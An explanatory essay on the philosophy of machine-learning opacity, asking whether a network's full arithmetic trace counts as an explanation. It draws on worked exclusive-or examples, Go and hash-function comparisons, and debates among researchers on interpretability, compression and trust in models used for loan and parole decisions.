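# Is machine-learning opacity a lack of explanation or an explanation too long to use, and what follows for trust?

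## What designers understand and what they cannot say

Machine learning is a way of programming computers in which people write a training algorithm rather than the rule that turns an input into an output. The algorithm adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a body of example data. The trained model consists of the final weights and the architecture (the layout of the calculation, which people choose beforehand). A bank, for instance, can run the incomes, ages and addresses of past borrowers through a training algorithm to get a model that scores new applicants for risk.

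Using the loan example, Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the kind of model, the learning algorithm and the data, but not the values that the weights end up with. They therefore do not fully determine how the model solves the problem. If the bank's model turns an applicant down, its developers can describe the training in full and recompute the score, but they may still have no usable answer when the applicant asks why.

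The usual name for this condition is opacity. Zednik follows the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys in calling a system opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Whether a system is opaque therefore depends on the person. A bank teller needs to know what to type into the income field, an auditor needs to know whether the score tracks something the law forbids, and a developer needs to know which part to change when the scores go wrong.

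People can also ask for an explanation of different things: the training algorithm, the trained model as a whole, or one output, such as a particular applicant's score. People wrote the training algorithm, but nobody wrote the trained model. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports that the philosopher Florian Boge has separate terms for opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it learns. A very small network shows how much these objects of explanation differ.

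### A network worked by hand

In the exclusive-or task, a network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its output should be high when exactly one input is 1 and low otherwise. A network that connects the inputs straight to the output cannot do this, because the patterns that overlap least (both off, both on) need the same answer. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) solves the task with one extra unit, called a hidden unit, between the inputs and the output. Each input connects to both the hidden unit and the output unit, and the hidden unit connects to the output unit. The network therefore has five weights, plus a bias for each of these two units. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its total, and training adjusts it as it adjusts the weights.

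Each unit multiplies every incoming number by the weight on its connection, then adds up the results and the bias. It passes the total through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The function can reach 0 or 1 only with infinitely large weights, so the three researchers used 0.1 and 0.9 as the target outputs instead.

Training starts from small random weights. For illustration, suppose the weights are 0.1 and −0.2 from the two inputs to the hidden unit, 0.2 and −0.1 from the inputs to the output unit, and 0.3 from the hidden unit to the output unit, with both biases 0. If the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the hidden unit's total is 0.1, so its value is 0.525. The output unit's total is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.525 = 0.358, so the output is 0.5884 instead of the correct 0.9.

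The training algorithm now works backwards from the shortfall of 0.3116:

- It multiplies the shortfall by the slope of the logistic function at that point, which is the output times one minus the output. This gives the output unit's error signal, 0.3116 × 0.5884 × 0.4116 = 0.0755.
- Each weight into the output unit changes by the learning rate (here 0.5) times this error signal times whatever the sending unit sent. The weight from the first input rises from 0.2 to 0.238 and the weight from the hidden unit from 0.3 to 0.320. The second input sent 0, so its weight stays put.
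- The hidden unit gets an error signal of its own, the output unit's signal times the connecting weight times the hidden unit's slope, or 0.0755 × 0.3 × 0.249 = 0.0056. The weight from the first input to the hidden unit creeps from 0.1 to 0.103.

The same rule changes the biases to 0.038 and 0.003. The same input now gives an output of 0.609 instead of 0.588. The training algorithm only repeats this process for all four patterns. In the run that Rumelhart and colleagues published, training took 558 sweeps through them.

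That run ended with weights of −6.4 from each of the two inputs to the hidden unit, −4.2 from each input to the output, and −9.4 from the hidden unit to the output, with an output bias of 6.3. With a hidden bias of 2.2, the network computes the following.

| Inputs | Hidden total | Hidden value | Output total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2.2 | 0.900 | −2.16 | 0.10 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | −4.2 | 0.015 | 1.96 | 0.88 |
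| 1, 1 | −10.6 | 0.000 | −2.10 | 0.11 |

A trace is a row of this table with every multiplication behind it written out. It is the complete record of the arithmetic a model uses to turn one input into one output.

The whole network also has a short explanation. The hidden unit comes on when neither input is on, and then it forces the output down. When both inputs are on, their direct connections force the output down. With exactly one input on, neither happens and the positive bias keeps the output high. The researchers got this explanation by looking at the finished weights. It appears nowhere in the training algorithm, and it was not their own design. Earlier in the same report, they had built an exclusive-or network by hand in which the hidden unit comes on when *both* inputs are on. Training arrived at what they call "a sort of mirror image" of that network.

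Even in a network with seven numbers, reading the weights one at a time is misleading, because each weight's effect depends on the rest of the network. The direct weight from the first input to the output is −4.2, which on its own would lower the output. But when the second input is off, switching on the first raises the output from 0.10 to 0.88, because it also shuts off the hidden unit. When the second input is on, switching on the first lowers the output from 0.88 to 0.11.

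A somewhat larger case can still be understood by inspection. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained a network with six inputs and two hidden units to tell whether a row of six binary digits is symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 sweeps, the weights on mirrored positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical row cancels to zero at both hidden units. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, which ensures that no other row cancels. A reader can check this explanation in a minute, but large language models have billions of weights, and nobody works out what they do by reading the weights this way.

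### Why full access does not help

People call a system opaque for largely unrelated reasons. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* lists as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity.

Secrecy is the easiest obstacle to understand. The same paper mentions a program that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is a black box because a company owns it, though its documentation indicates that the model is not especially complicated. Disclosure would remove that obstacle. Lack of technical skill is a different one. If a bank published all its code and weights, most applicants would still not understand them, though an expert they hired might. Education or hired help can overcome this obstacle, at least in principle.

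Burrell's remaining kind of opacity is a mismatch between training, which optimises a function of very many variables at once, and human reasoning, which works on a much smaller scale and in terms that mean something to people. Neither disclosure nor expertise closes that gap. Páez (2025), in *Explainability of Algorithms*, says the inner workings of neural networks are inaccessible to any human being, "including their designers and developers". Zednik observes that developers normally have the values of the weights and are often the first to call for further explanation.

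Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes a case in which the other two obstacles are absent. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have to discard all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second, and some were considering deep learning (networks with many layers) to sort them. They had access to the code and the necessary mathematical skills, but the new sorting algorithms were so complex that no one could reconstruct why some collisions were classed as interesting and others were discarded.

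Zednik gives two reasons why knowing the weights is not enough to explain a network. First, the weights interact nonlinearly, as the −4.2 above does on a tiny scale, so a person can know each one without knowing what they do together. Second, many deep networks form representations of abstract properties that do not correspond to individual weights, and for many purposes an explanation would have to mention those representations.

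This opacity depends partly on human choices. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that whoever picks the algorithm controls the extent of the problem, and that the performance gap between opaque and explainable models is often small. A bank can choose an interpretable model, one simple or constrained enough that people can follow its computation. So an institution that uses technical opacity as an excuse may have chosen that opacity. From here on, "opacity" means only the mismatch that remains when a person has full access and knows how to use it.

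### Kinds of understanding

The phrase "understanding the system" is still too broad. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes kinds of understanding by what a person understands.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training algorithm. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution. They had no such guarantee for deep learning when Lipton wrote, and he said of its training procedures that "we don't understand how they work." Designers understand the training in the sense that they know every step, but they don't know in advance that it will succeed. Rumelhart and colleagues taught networks exclusive-or hundreds of times, and twice the training got stuck at weights that gave 0.5 for two of the four input patterns. They reported that such failures seemed rare, but that they did not know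 how often they occurred.

*Decomposability* means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a branch in a decision tree might read "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns against relying too heavily on these meanings, since even in a linear model the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can change sign depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity.

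*Simulatability*, the strictest of Lipton's notions, requires that a person be able to take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the output. The exclusive-or network meets this standard, but a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 32 years to work through a network that used each of a billion weights once. Size matters more than the type of model, and Lipton notes that a deep enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

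Creel distinguishes three levels at which a program can be transparent. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, *structural transparency* is knowing how the code implements that algorithm, and *run transparency* is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. She argues that a person can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were meant to compute, but found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays flip stored bits, and reading the program would not reveal this.

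Machine learning complicates Creel's scheme because it involves two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. Lipton's algorithmic transparency covers only the learning algorithm. Creel's functional transparency covers both, and in her view deep networks fall short on the second because people don't know how the learned algorithm classifies its inputs, even though they know the algorithm that produced it.

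A *global explanation* accounts for a model's behaviour on all inputs, as the account of the hidden unit does for exclusive-or. A *local explanation* accounts for one output, or for behaviour near one input. For example, the output for (1, 0) is high because one active input is enough to turn off the hidden unit but not enough to outweigh the bias by itself. An explanation of either sort is *faithful* if it matches what the model computes, rather than merely sounding plausible. Discussing the European Union's plans for a right to explanation, Lipton asked how anyone could show such an explanation to be "correct and not merely appeasing".

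"Matches" can be taken more or less strictly, since an account can match the function a network computes without matching the steps it takes. For example, someone who believes that the hidden unit in the trained network comes on when both inputs are on will predict all four outputs correctly but be wrong about how the network gets them.

A developer can have the full trace of an output and still be unable to explain it. The problem may only be length, as on the view associated with Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording that the explanation exists but is too long for anyone to use. Or a record of arithmetic, however short, may not by itself answer a "why" question.

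Whether trust requires an explanation may depend on what trust means. Lipton remarks that if trust is just confidence that a model will perform well, people can trust a sufficiently accurate model and an explanation would serve no purpose. But he also allows that people may care about which cases a model gets right, and about goals that weren't measured in training. Even if the bank's risk model has an excellent record of predicting repayment, the applicant it turned down might still be owed a reason.

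## The view that the explanation exists and is only too long

The blogger Scott Alexander gave his impressions of an AI safety conference in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, February 2017). One theme of the talks was that machine-learning systems cannot give reasons for their choices and that people can hardly read them off the weights. Alexander imagined a prisoner who asks why he was refused parole and hears that "nobody knows and it's impossible to find out even in principle". He thought this would be hard to accept even if the system predicted reoffending better than any person could.

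Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, objected to the phrase "in principle". He agreed that neural networks are opaque in some important sense, but thought such phrases obscured what that sense was. Anyone who has the weights can write the network's choice out as a sum, such as 0.79316 times one input, plus 0.020733 times a smaller sum of other inputs, and so on for another 20 or 1,000 terms. In his view, the sum is hard to understand mostly because the network encodes so much information, and partly because its designers had goals other than clarity. He compared it to large, carelessly maintained software projects and to the tax code. People accept that the tax code's implications for a complicated estate can be worked out, even though few can say what they are.

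McCluskey thought human judges were no easier to defend than the network. He expected that someone could go through the prisoner's sum and argue that every factor in it looked fairly sensible. In principle, though often not in practice, they could also trace the factors back to the training examples that people chose. He did not claim that this would settle whether the decision was fair. If the network rated orange-haired people as more likely to reoffend than bald people, the examples might be skewed, or the network might have found a real predictor. Telling these apart takes knowledge of people that the sum does not contain.

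### Writing the sum out

The sum printed in the post uses only multiplication and addition. Real networks also pass their totals through nonlinear functions such as the logistic function. Without them, the nested brackets would collapse into one layer of weights, which cannot compute exclusive-or. So it is not obvious that an exact sum exists for a modern network.

For one input at a time, such an explanation very nearly exists. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, worked one out for several families of language models. Such a model splits text into word-pieces, represents each as a list of numbers, and computes a new list that determines the next word-piece. Many of the curved functions inside it multiply a number by a factor that depends on that number. One of them, called Swish, multiplies x by the logistic function of x. At x = 2 the factor is 0.881 and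 the result is 1.762. Freezing the factor at 0.881 leaves an ordinary weighted term that gives exactly the right answer at x = 2. Golden froze all such factors at the values they took for one text. The resulting sum of weighted terms reproduced the model's output with an error of about one part in a million at 32-bit precision.

Llama 3.2 3B, a model with about three billion weights, represents each word-piece and its output as lists of 3,072 numbers. The sum therefore needs a grid of 3,072 × 3,072 coefficients, about 9.4 million, for every word-piece in the text. One test phrase, "The bridge out of Marin is the", has seven words and so needs at least 66 million coefficients. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of about 21,500 terms, which a person could read in six hours at one per second. McCluskey underestimated the number of terms but was right about the form. Much of the length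 may be unnecessary, since Golden found that a few patterns in each grid could approximate its effect.

However, the sum holds only for that exact text. With the factor frozen at 0.881, Swish at x = 3 would be 2.64 instead of the true 2.86, and in a whole language model such errors are large enough that the sum fails even for nearby inputs. From a sum like this, the prisoner could learn how the network combined the numbers in his file, but not what it would have done if he had been two years older.

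Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, also argues, on different grounds, that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms. Computers are deterministic, so engineers can design any system, even one that uses random numbers, to let them rerun its decisions later. If they cannot, he blames poor engineering. He adds that people can understand a system without following its mechanism. They can ask what its designers meant it to do and why they built it that way (he calls this intensional understanding), or measure its inputs, outputs and effects (extensional understanding). The news organisation ProPublica took the latter approach with COMPAS, a risk score used in bail decisions, and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees.

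Kroll, however, agrees with McCluskey only in part. He attributes inscrutability to the choices of the people in control and denies that complexity is an excuse, pointing out that aviation systems are very complex and still come with robust guarantees of safety. He says that an operator who applies a learned model without working out whether it suits its purpose has committed malpractice. He would also rather have operators publish their assumptions and tests than explain each decision. His argument therefore supports the claim that an explanation exists, but not the claim that its length is the obstacle.

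### What people want from an explanation

If the sum exists, someone who holds this view still has to say why it satisfies nobody. McCluskey suspected that people want several things from an explanation at once and have not asked whether they are feasible:

- a translation into ordinary or philosophical language that loses no information
- no arbitrary-looking numbers
- something that fits in working memory
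- the part that matters in the present context, with the complexity that handles obscure cases hidden
- an understanding that fully reflects the human intentions behind a category, such as what people mean by "chair"

An explanation that fits in working memory plainly has to be short. Keeping to the present context also shortens it, because it means leaving things out. The dislike of arbitrary-looking numbers is only partly about length. Rounding 0.79316 to 0.8 makes the sum shorter, but the prisoner may still ask why the number is 0.8. The wishes for ordinary language and for a match with human intentions are not about length, and a translation into those terms that lost nothing would probably be longer than the original.

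So even on this list, length accounts for only about half of what people find missing. McCluskey could answer that some of the other demands are unreasonable. He thought several were at least as hard to meet as building human-level AI, and that only the one about human intentions concerned something the models of 2017 lacked and might need. Either way, the prisoner mostly needs the part of the sum that applies to his own case, and if that part is short enough, he may not care about the rest.

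### Why learned knowledge is hard to shorten

People often shorten long documents, so there must be a reason they can't do the same here. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, which advises neuroscientists on how to study the brain, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) offer one. They observe that under 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but describing the trained network takes millions of weights. The contrast has since grown. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines of Python that rely on no outside software, while the largest models with published weights now have over a trillion weights.

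Lillicrap and Kording say that people "undeniably understand" the short code, and that compactness has so far been necessary for any understanding they would call meaningful. They do not say compactness is sufficient, and according to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), even designers with full access to the learning process might not understand how the network learns.

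Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the view mainly with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules in order of importance never loses. Nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a Go position. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably probable Go games at about 10^1600 (800 moves with 100 options each), so a rule that eliminated half of them would still leave 5 × 10^1599. They also think that the rules of good play have a heavy tail: after any small number of them, the remaining rules still hold a lot of information about how to play better. People have long written instructional books on Go without managing to distil the game.

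The number of possible Go games is, on its own, weak evidence that Go has no short winning strategy. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from piles, and with enough large piles the number of possible games is astronomical. Yet the winning strategy fits in one line: write the pile sizes in binary and always leave an even number of ones in every column. The failure of the Go books is better evidence, though nobody has shown that a short set of rules for Go cannot exist. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge this and suggest that researchers might look for a proof that some trained networks are impossible to understand.

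A better argument is that a network that performs as well as people do must get the same sort of information from the same complicated world and store it. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones in it. They have to learn these facts, because none of them follows from anything else and nobody is born knowing them. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people know about 30,000 categories of objects, with perhaps megabytes of information about them, plus more than a megabyte about their own language. Lillicrap and Kording expect short models to work where the world is simple, as with the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves.

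Lillicrap and Kording use this argument to question whether a few quantities could describe a brain as well as temperature and pressure describe a gas, whose atoms nobody can track one by one. They point out that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life. A short description might still help to predict something in particular, but they doubt that one could perform the brain's tasks in a domain too complicated to describe briefly.

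In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested something close to the balloon argument on language models. Other researchers had reported that the number of weights a model needs for a given level of capability halves about every three and a half months, which suggests that models can be compressed a great deal. Li wrote a test of 1,400 factual questions, many on obscure subjects such as the founding years of institutions and the specialities of little-known researchers. Across 100 models with known release dates, the estimated improvement of newer models over older ones of the same size was a tenth of what the halving trend predicts, and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

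In Li's interpretation, skills such as reasoning and following instructions compress as methods improve, but isolated facts do not. Specifying the year a university was founded takes about nine bits, even if the year is known to fall between 1500 and 2025. Published estimates of what a weight can store range from two to four bits, so the year uses the capacity of two to five weights. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates 3.6 bits, and at that rate a model with 70 billion weights could hold more than 30 gigabytes.

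This supports the balloon argument, but less strongly than it may appear from the numbers. Li is the sole author, works at a company, and deliberately picked questions that nobody could answer by reasoning. He also dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which helps produce a neat relation between size and knowledge. If skills do compress, the argument applies much less to them than to facts. A parole model that reads a few dozen entries in a file has far less information about the world to store than a language model does.

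A description can also be long without being opaque. A telephone directory can hardly be compressed, but it is easy to use because readers can look up the one entry they need, whereas a network's weights come with no index. Lillicrap and Kording allow that researchers may one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, good enough that programmers could write a strong Go player in it without any training. Such a language might help even if the full description of a network remained enormous.

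In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording could report little progress towards compressing neural networks into a form people could understand. Researchers could not readily compress networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the two thought that no one familiar with the available methods would claim a good understanding of the image classifier AlexNet, the Go program AlphaGo or the language model GPT-2. Those remarks are too old to show what researchers can explain today. But their description of even the compressed networks as not humanly understandable is still hard to square with the view that length is the whole problem, since a person reading one number per second could read all 100,000 in about 28 hours.

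### Too long for whom

How long is too long depends on the reader, and Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, quoted earlier through Zednik, reflects this. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, adds a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know everything about it that matters for knowledge. He means impossible in practice, and says the computations in most simulations are so fast and complex that no person or group could reproduce or understand them. Zednik takes the relevant limits to be time, money and computing power. A network that is opaque to every human might be clear to something with a larger memory, and Lillicrap and Kording also suggest that a superhuman AI might understand networks that people never will.

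A calculation shows how far beyond human limits a trace can be. To produce one word-piece, a language model does roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. This is the rule of thumb in JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide to the arithmetic of language models, and the research group EleutherAI gives the same figure. The exclusive-or network has five weights, so apart from the logistic function its trace has ten operations, which take ten seconds to read at one a second. A model with 70 billion weights, if it uses them all, does about 140 billion operations:

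140,000,000,000 seconds ÷ 31,557,600 seconds in a year ≈ 4,400 years

That figure is for one word-piece and assumes no sleep. A reply of 100 word-pieces would take about 440,000 years. Ten thousand people could split the calculation for one word-piece and finish in a little over five months, but none of them would have seen more than a ten-thousandth of it, so it is hard to say who would then understand the output.

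In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) distinguish lacking access to the steps of a justification from having access but being unable to survey them, that is, to check them all in the time and with the mental capacity that people have. Humphreys's definition treats them as one. The developers of a language model have access to all 140 billion operations but cannot survey them.

What counts as one step, though, depends on what the reader already knows. Durán and Formanek give the example of a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who knows how it works can treat it as a single step, and someone who knows all the basic circuits can follow a short machine-code program from beginning to end. Humphreys similarly observes that one mathematician may need a step in a proof spelled out when another finds it too trivial to mention. He also thinks that if mathematicians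 found an exact solution to equations that scientists can now only simulate, the simulation would no longer be opaque.

This is probably the most hopeful version of the view. If the explanation is too long because its steps are small, researchers can shorten it by finding bigger steps that people can learn once and reuse. Engineers designed the half-adder to serve as such a step, but nobody designed the parts of a trained network, and it may not have any that people can learn to recognise.

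*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* still gives complexity beyond human comprehension as one of the main reasons models are opaque, but Humphreys came to think that complexity was not the only reason. In 2008 he had already quoted the physicist Steven Weinberg, who doubted that anyone could recognise turbulence or temperature in a "mountain of computer tape" recording every molecule in a glass of water. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), he later described deep networks as having "representational opacity". He and Ramón Alvarado argued that opaque representations have features that match no familiar concepts in language, and that some may be permanently unknowable. If so, someone who spent 4,400 years reading the whole trace might still have no words for what the network had picked out.

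## The view that a complete trace is not yet an explanation

Anyone can read the exclusive-or network's whole trace in about ten seconds. When only the first input is on, the hidden unit's value is 0.015 and the output is 0.88. If someone who has read every step behind those two numbers still lacks an explanation, the trace's length is not the reason.

The trace leaves out some things a reader might want to know. The first input helped to make the output high, although the trace shows it lowering the output unit's total. The 0.015 means that at least one input is on, but nothing in the trace shows this. Nor does the trace show that switching on the second input would have changed the result, because that would be a different run with its own trace.

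People who think length is the only problem can reply that anyone with the weights can answer all these questions by running the network on all four inputs and comparing the results. That is true, but the explanation then comes from the comparison, not from the trace of the output in question. Comparing every run also quickly becomes impossible as inputs get larger, since there are about 10^30 ways to fill in a form with 100 yes-or-no boxes.

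In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook call what a complete trace lacks functional understanding. This means knowing how the parts of a trained system work together to produce its behaviour, and therefore being able to anticipate what it will do with new inputs. Their example is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the most influential part of the picture would pick out the label, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who studied the network's internals found units that respond both to images and to text, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict.

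Kästner and Crook think that no number of explanations of single outputs adds up to this kind of understanding. The apple is an imperfect example, since testing a few more labelled objects would also have exposed the habit. But a tester would have had to think of trying them, and Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing gave no warning. They recommend mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's internals how it works, step by step, in terms people can understand. They would borrow its methods from biology. Researchers break a behaviour down into simpler functions, look for the parts that carry out each one, and use what they find to put the system back together.

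### Engines and blueprints

Interpretability researchers often discuss a trade-off between how complete and precise a description of a network is and how long it is. One of them, Lucius Bushnaq, called such considerations premature in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that he did not understand how OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could talk, in the way that a 17th-century scholar would not understand how a Toyota Corolla could move. The scholar needs a basic understanding of combustion engines, not a blueprint of every plate and cable. Bushnaq wanted the equivalent for language models, a sketch of some Python code that could talk and that he could write himself, without any training algorithm.

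Jason Gross, first author of *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues, 2024), objected in a reply that the length of the blueprint was "the wrong 'length'" (*All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies*). He thinks understanding comes from compressing the trace of the network running on every item in its training data. That trace is vastly longer than the list of weights. Running a model with 70 billion weights once on each of the 1.4 trillion word-pieces it learned from would take about 2 × 10^23 operations, nearly 3 trillion for every weight.

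Gross then used the car example to argue against Bushnaq. If the scholar understands how a spark forms in a spark plug, and that petrol ignites and expands, a frame-by-frame description of the moving Corolla would eventually convince him that it could move. His only remaining problem would be fitting the whole description into his head at once. Gross added that people already have the corresponding building blocks for neural networks, namely the arithmetic operations.

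This sounds like the view that length is the whole problem, but Gross and Bushnaq may want much the same thing. At 3,000 revolutions a minute, each cylinder of a four-stroke engine completes 25 cycles a second, so a record of an hour's drive contains 90,000 nearly identical cycles per cylinder. The obvious way to compress the record is to describe the cycle once and add that it repeats. The result describes how a combustion engine works, whereas a shorter blueprint would still be a list of parts.

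The network that detects symmetrical rows of six digits is a numerical example of the same point. There are 64 possible rows, and the crudest way to prove that the network classifies them all correctly is to run it on each one. But the weights on mirrored positions cancel, so all eight symmetrical rows send the same total to each hidden unit. Someone who notices this can check all eight with a single run. Gross's approach measures understanding by how much it reduces the computation a proof needs. The proof establishes how far a model's behaviour can depart from a stated claim, and its length is the amount of computation needed to check this. Gross has asked what would be wrong with defining an explanation as a formal proof.

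In the AXRP interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross conceded that proofs are very hard to get, and said the main lessons so far were about what a mechanistic explanation is and where researchers should look. One lesson is that a network's nonlinear functions seem to be the hardest parts to compress.

Others who replied to Bushnaq doubted that language models have an engine to find. One guessed that something close to his sketch exists but would be mostly unilluminating, and that an illuminating account might exist but be tremendously complex. Another suspected that these models are vast piles of rules of thumb, except where a task has a simple algorithm, and thought that even a very small model that writes children's stories would probably turn into tens or hundreds of megabytes of tangled code. A third asked how hopeful anyone would be of writing such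 a sketch for a smart person's brain.

In a later post, Bushnaq accepted part of this. He guessed that much of what GPT-4's weights hold is like database entries and memorised sequences of words. But he thought researchers could understand the general pattern from a couple of examples and ignore most of the rest, because he was confused about the parts that work in ways nobody yet knows how to program.

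### Three lengths and two test cases

Bushnaq and Gross were talking about different lengths. One is the length of the program, which for a network means its architecture and weights. Another is the length of the trace, which records the program's run. A third is the length of the simplest account of an output that a person could follow, and this is usually the one people want to be short. These lengths can differ enormously. A telephone directory is long, but any lookup in it is easy to explain, whereas a cryptographic hash function is a short program whose outputs are hard to explain.

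| | Program | Run for one input | Shortest known account of one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or network | 7 numbers | 10 operations | A sentence |
| Directory of 100,000 names | 100,000 entries | About 17 comparisons | One entry |
| SHA-256 hash of a short message | Under 100 lines | Roughly 2,000 operations | Nothing much shorter than the run |
| Language model with 70 billion weights | 70 billion numbers | 140 billion operations per word-piece | Mostly unknown |

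The telephone directory is long but not opaque. A reader can find a name in about 17 comparisons by repeatedly halving the part of the alphabet left to search. The directory gives a certain number for a person because that person's entry contains it. The company's reasons for assigning the number are a separate matter. Anyone who has looked up two names understands how the whole directory works, so if Bushnaq is right about the database entries, much of a language model's length may likewise be no obstacle to understanding it.

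A cryptographic hash, by contrast, turns a message of any length into a fixed number of bits from which nobody can feasibly recover the message. SHA-256, a standard published by the US government, produces 256 bits. Its designers chose every step, and for a short message a person could read through the steps in under an hour. Yet nobody can give an explanation of why the first bit came out as 1 that is much shorter than the whole calculation. Changing a single letter of the message alters about half the bits, and the only known way to find out which ones is to run the program again. Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe Stephen Wolfram's term for such cases. A process is *computationally irreducible* if the only way to learn its outcome is to simulate it, and even simple laws can produce such processes.

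The hash is awkward for the view that opacity is only a matter of length, because its program and its run are both short enough to read. A defender of that view could answer that the calculation is the whole reason for the 1, with nothing more to know. This seems right, since the designers wanted a function whose outputs follow no usable pattern. But if so, a trace can be the best explanation available and still give its reader no idea what a slightly different message would have produced.

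Trained networks are unlikely to be this bad throughout. Training favours weights that capture regularities in the data, because these regularities let the network handle new inputs. We therefore have some reason to expect shorter accounts of what a network does by generalising, and less reason to expect them of what it has memorised.

### Understanding as compression

Gross's idea that understanding comes from compressing the record has a counterpart in philosophy. Daniel Wilkenfeld, as Lawrence and colleagues summarise him, holds that people understand something better if they can generate more information about it from less stored information. Someone who knows a pendulum's equation and starting point can work out its position at any moment, so they understand it better than someone who has memorised a table of positions.

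The hash function SHA-256 is a problem for the simplest version of the idea that explanation is compression. Anyone who memorised its short program could in principle generate endless outputs without being able to say anything interesting about any of them. Similarly, a short training recipe and the data are enough to regenerate a network's weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that zip files are shorter than the originals but not obviously easier to understand. They conclude that explanations are the compressions that help people understand, which is probably true but doesn't identify which compressions those are.

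Lawrence and colleagues describe two other accounts that are more informative. Henk de Regt's test is whether people can reason qualitatively about a theory's consequences, without exact calculation. Finnur Dellsén's is whether they grasp a model of what depends on what. Someone who knows that the exclusive-or network's hidden unit comes on only when both inputs are off passes both tests, while someone who has only the trace of one output, or the program for a hash, passes neither. Gross's measure also avoids the problem with the hash, because it counts the steps needed to check a claim rather than the length of the code that generates the outputs.

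However, a rule can pass de Regt's test and still leave people dissatisfied. For example, the parole model might rate orange-haired people as more likely to reoffend. Anyone could apply that one-line rule, but a prisoner with orange hair would still ask what his hair has to do with reoffending. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) argues that people conflate two complaints: that a model is inscrutable, meaning nobody can grasp its rules, and that it is nonintuitive, meaning people can grasp the rules but cannot see why they are what they are.

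Shortening an explanation helps only with inscrutability. To judge the hair rule, someone would also need to know about the people it describes and what the developers told the model to predict. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to explain a model and also document the decisions behind it. Their argument limits what either side can promise, because neither the trace nor any summary of it contains this information.

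### Whether the explanation is already inside

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept part of each side's position. They agree that a trained network already contains explanations of its behaviour, a position they call the Explanatory View. But they think researchers still have to extract these explanations, and they compare researchers to a physicist who can see and move every particle in a system without understanding it. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical or numerical details that implement the algorithm. People know essentially everything about a network's implementation but still want to know its algorithm.

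Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of a network in terms of its own learned structures its ur-explanation. A proposed explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's. Matching the outputs is not enough. The account of the exclusive-or network in which the hidden unit comes on when both inputs are on therefore fails the test.

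A trace, however, matches the intermediate values perfectly because it consists of them, so it does not lack faithfulness in this sense. On Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account, an explanation differs from a trace in that it compresses and people can understand it. Whether such explanations exist for large networks is an open question, as they acknowledge. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if the principle is false, which is a reason to hope that it is true but not evidence for it. They also allow that some networks may have memorised their answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

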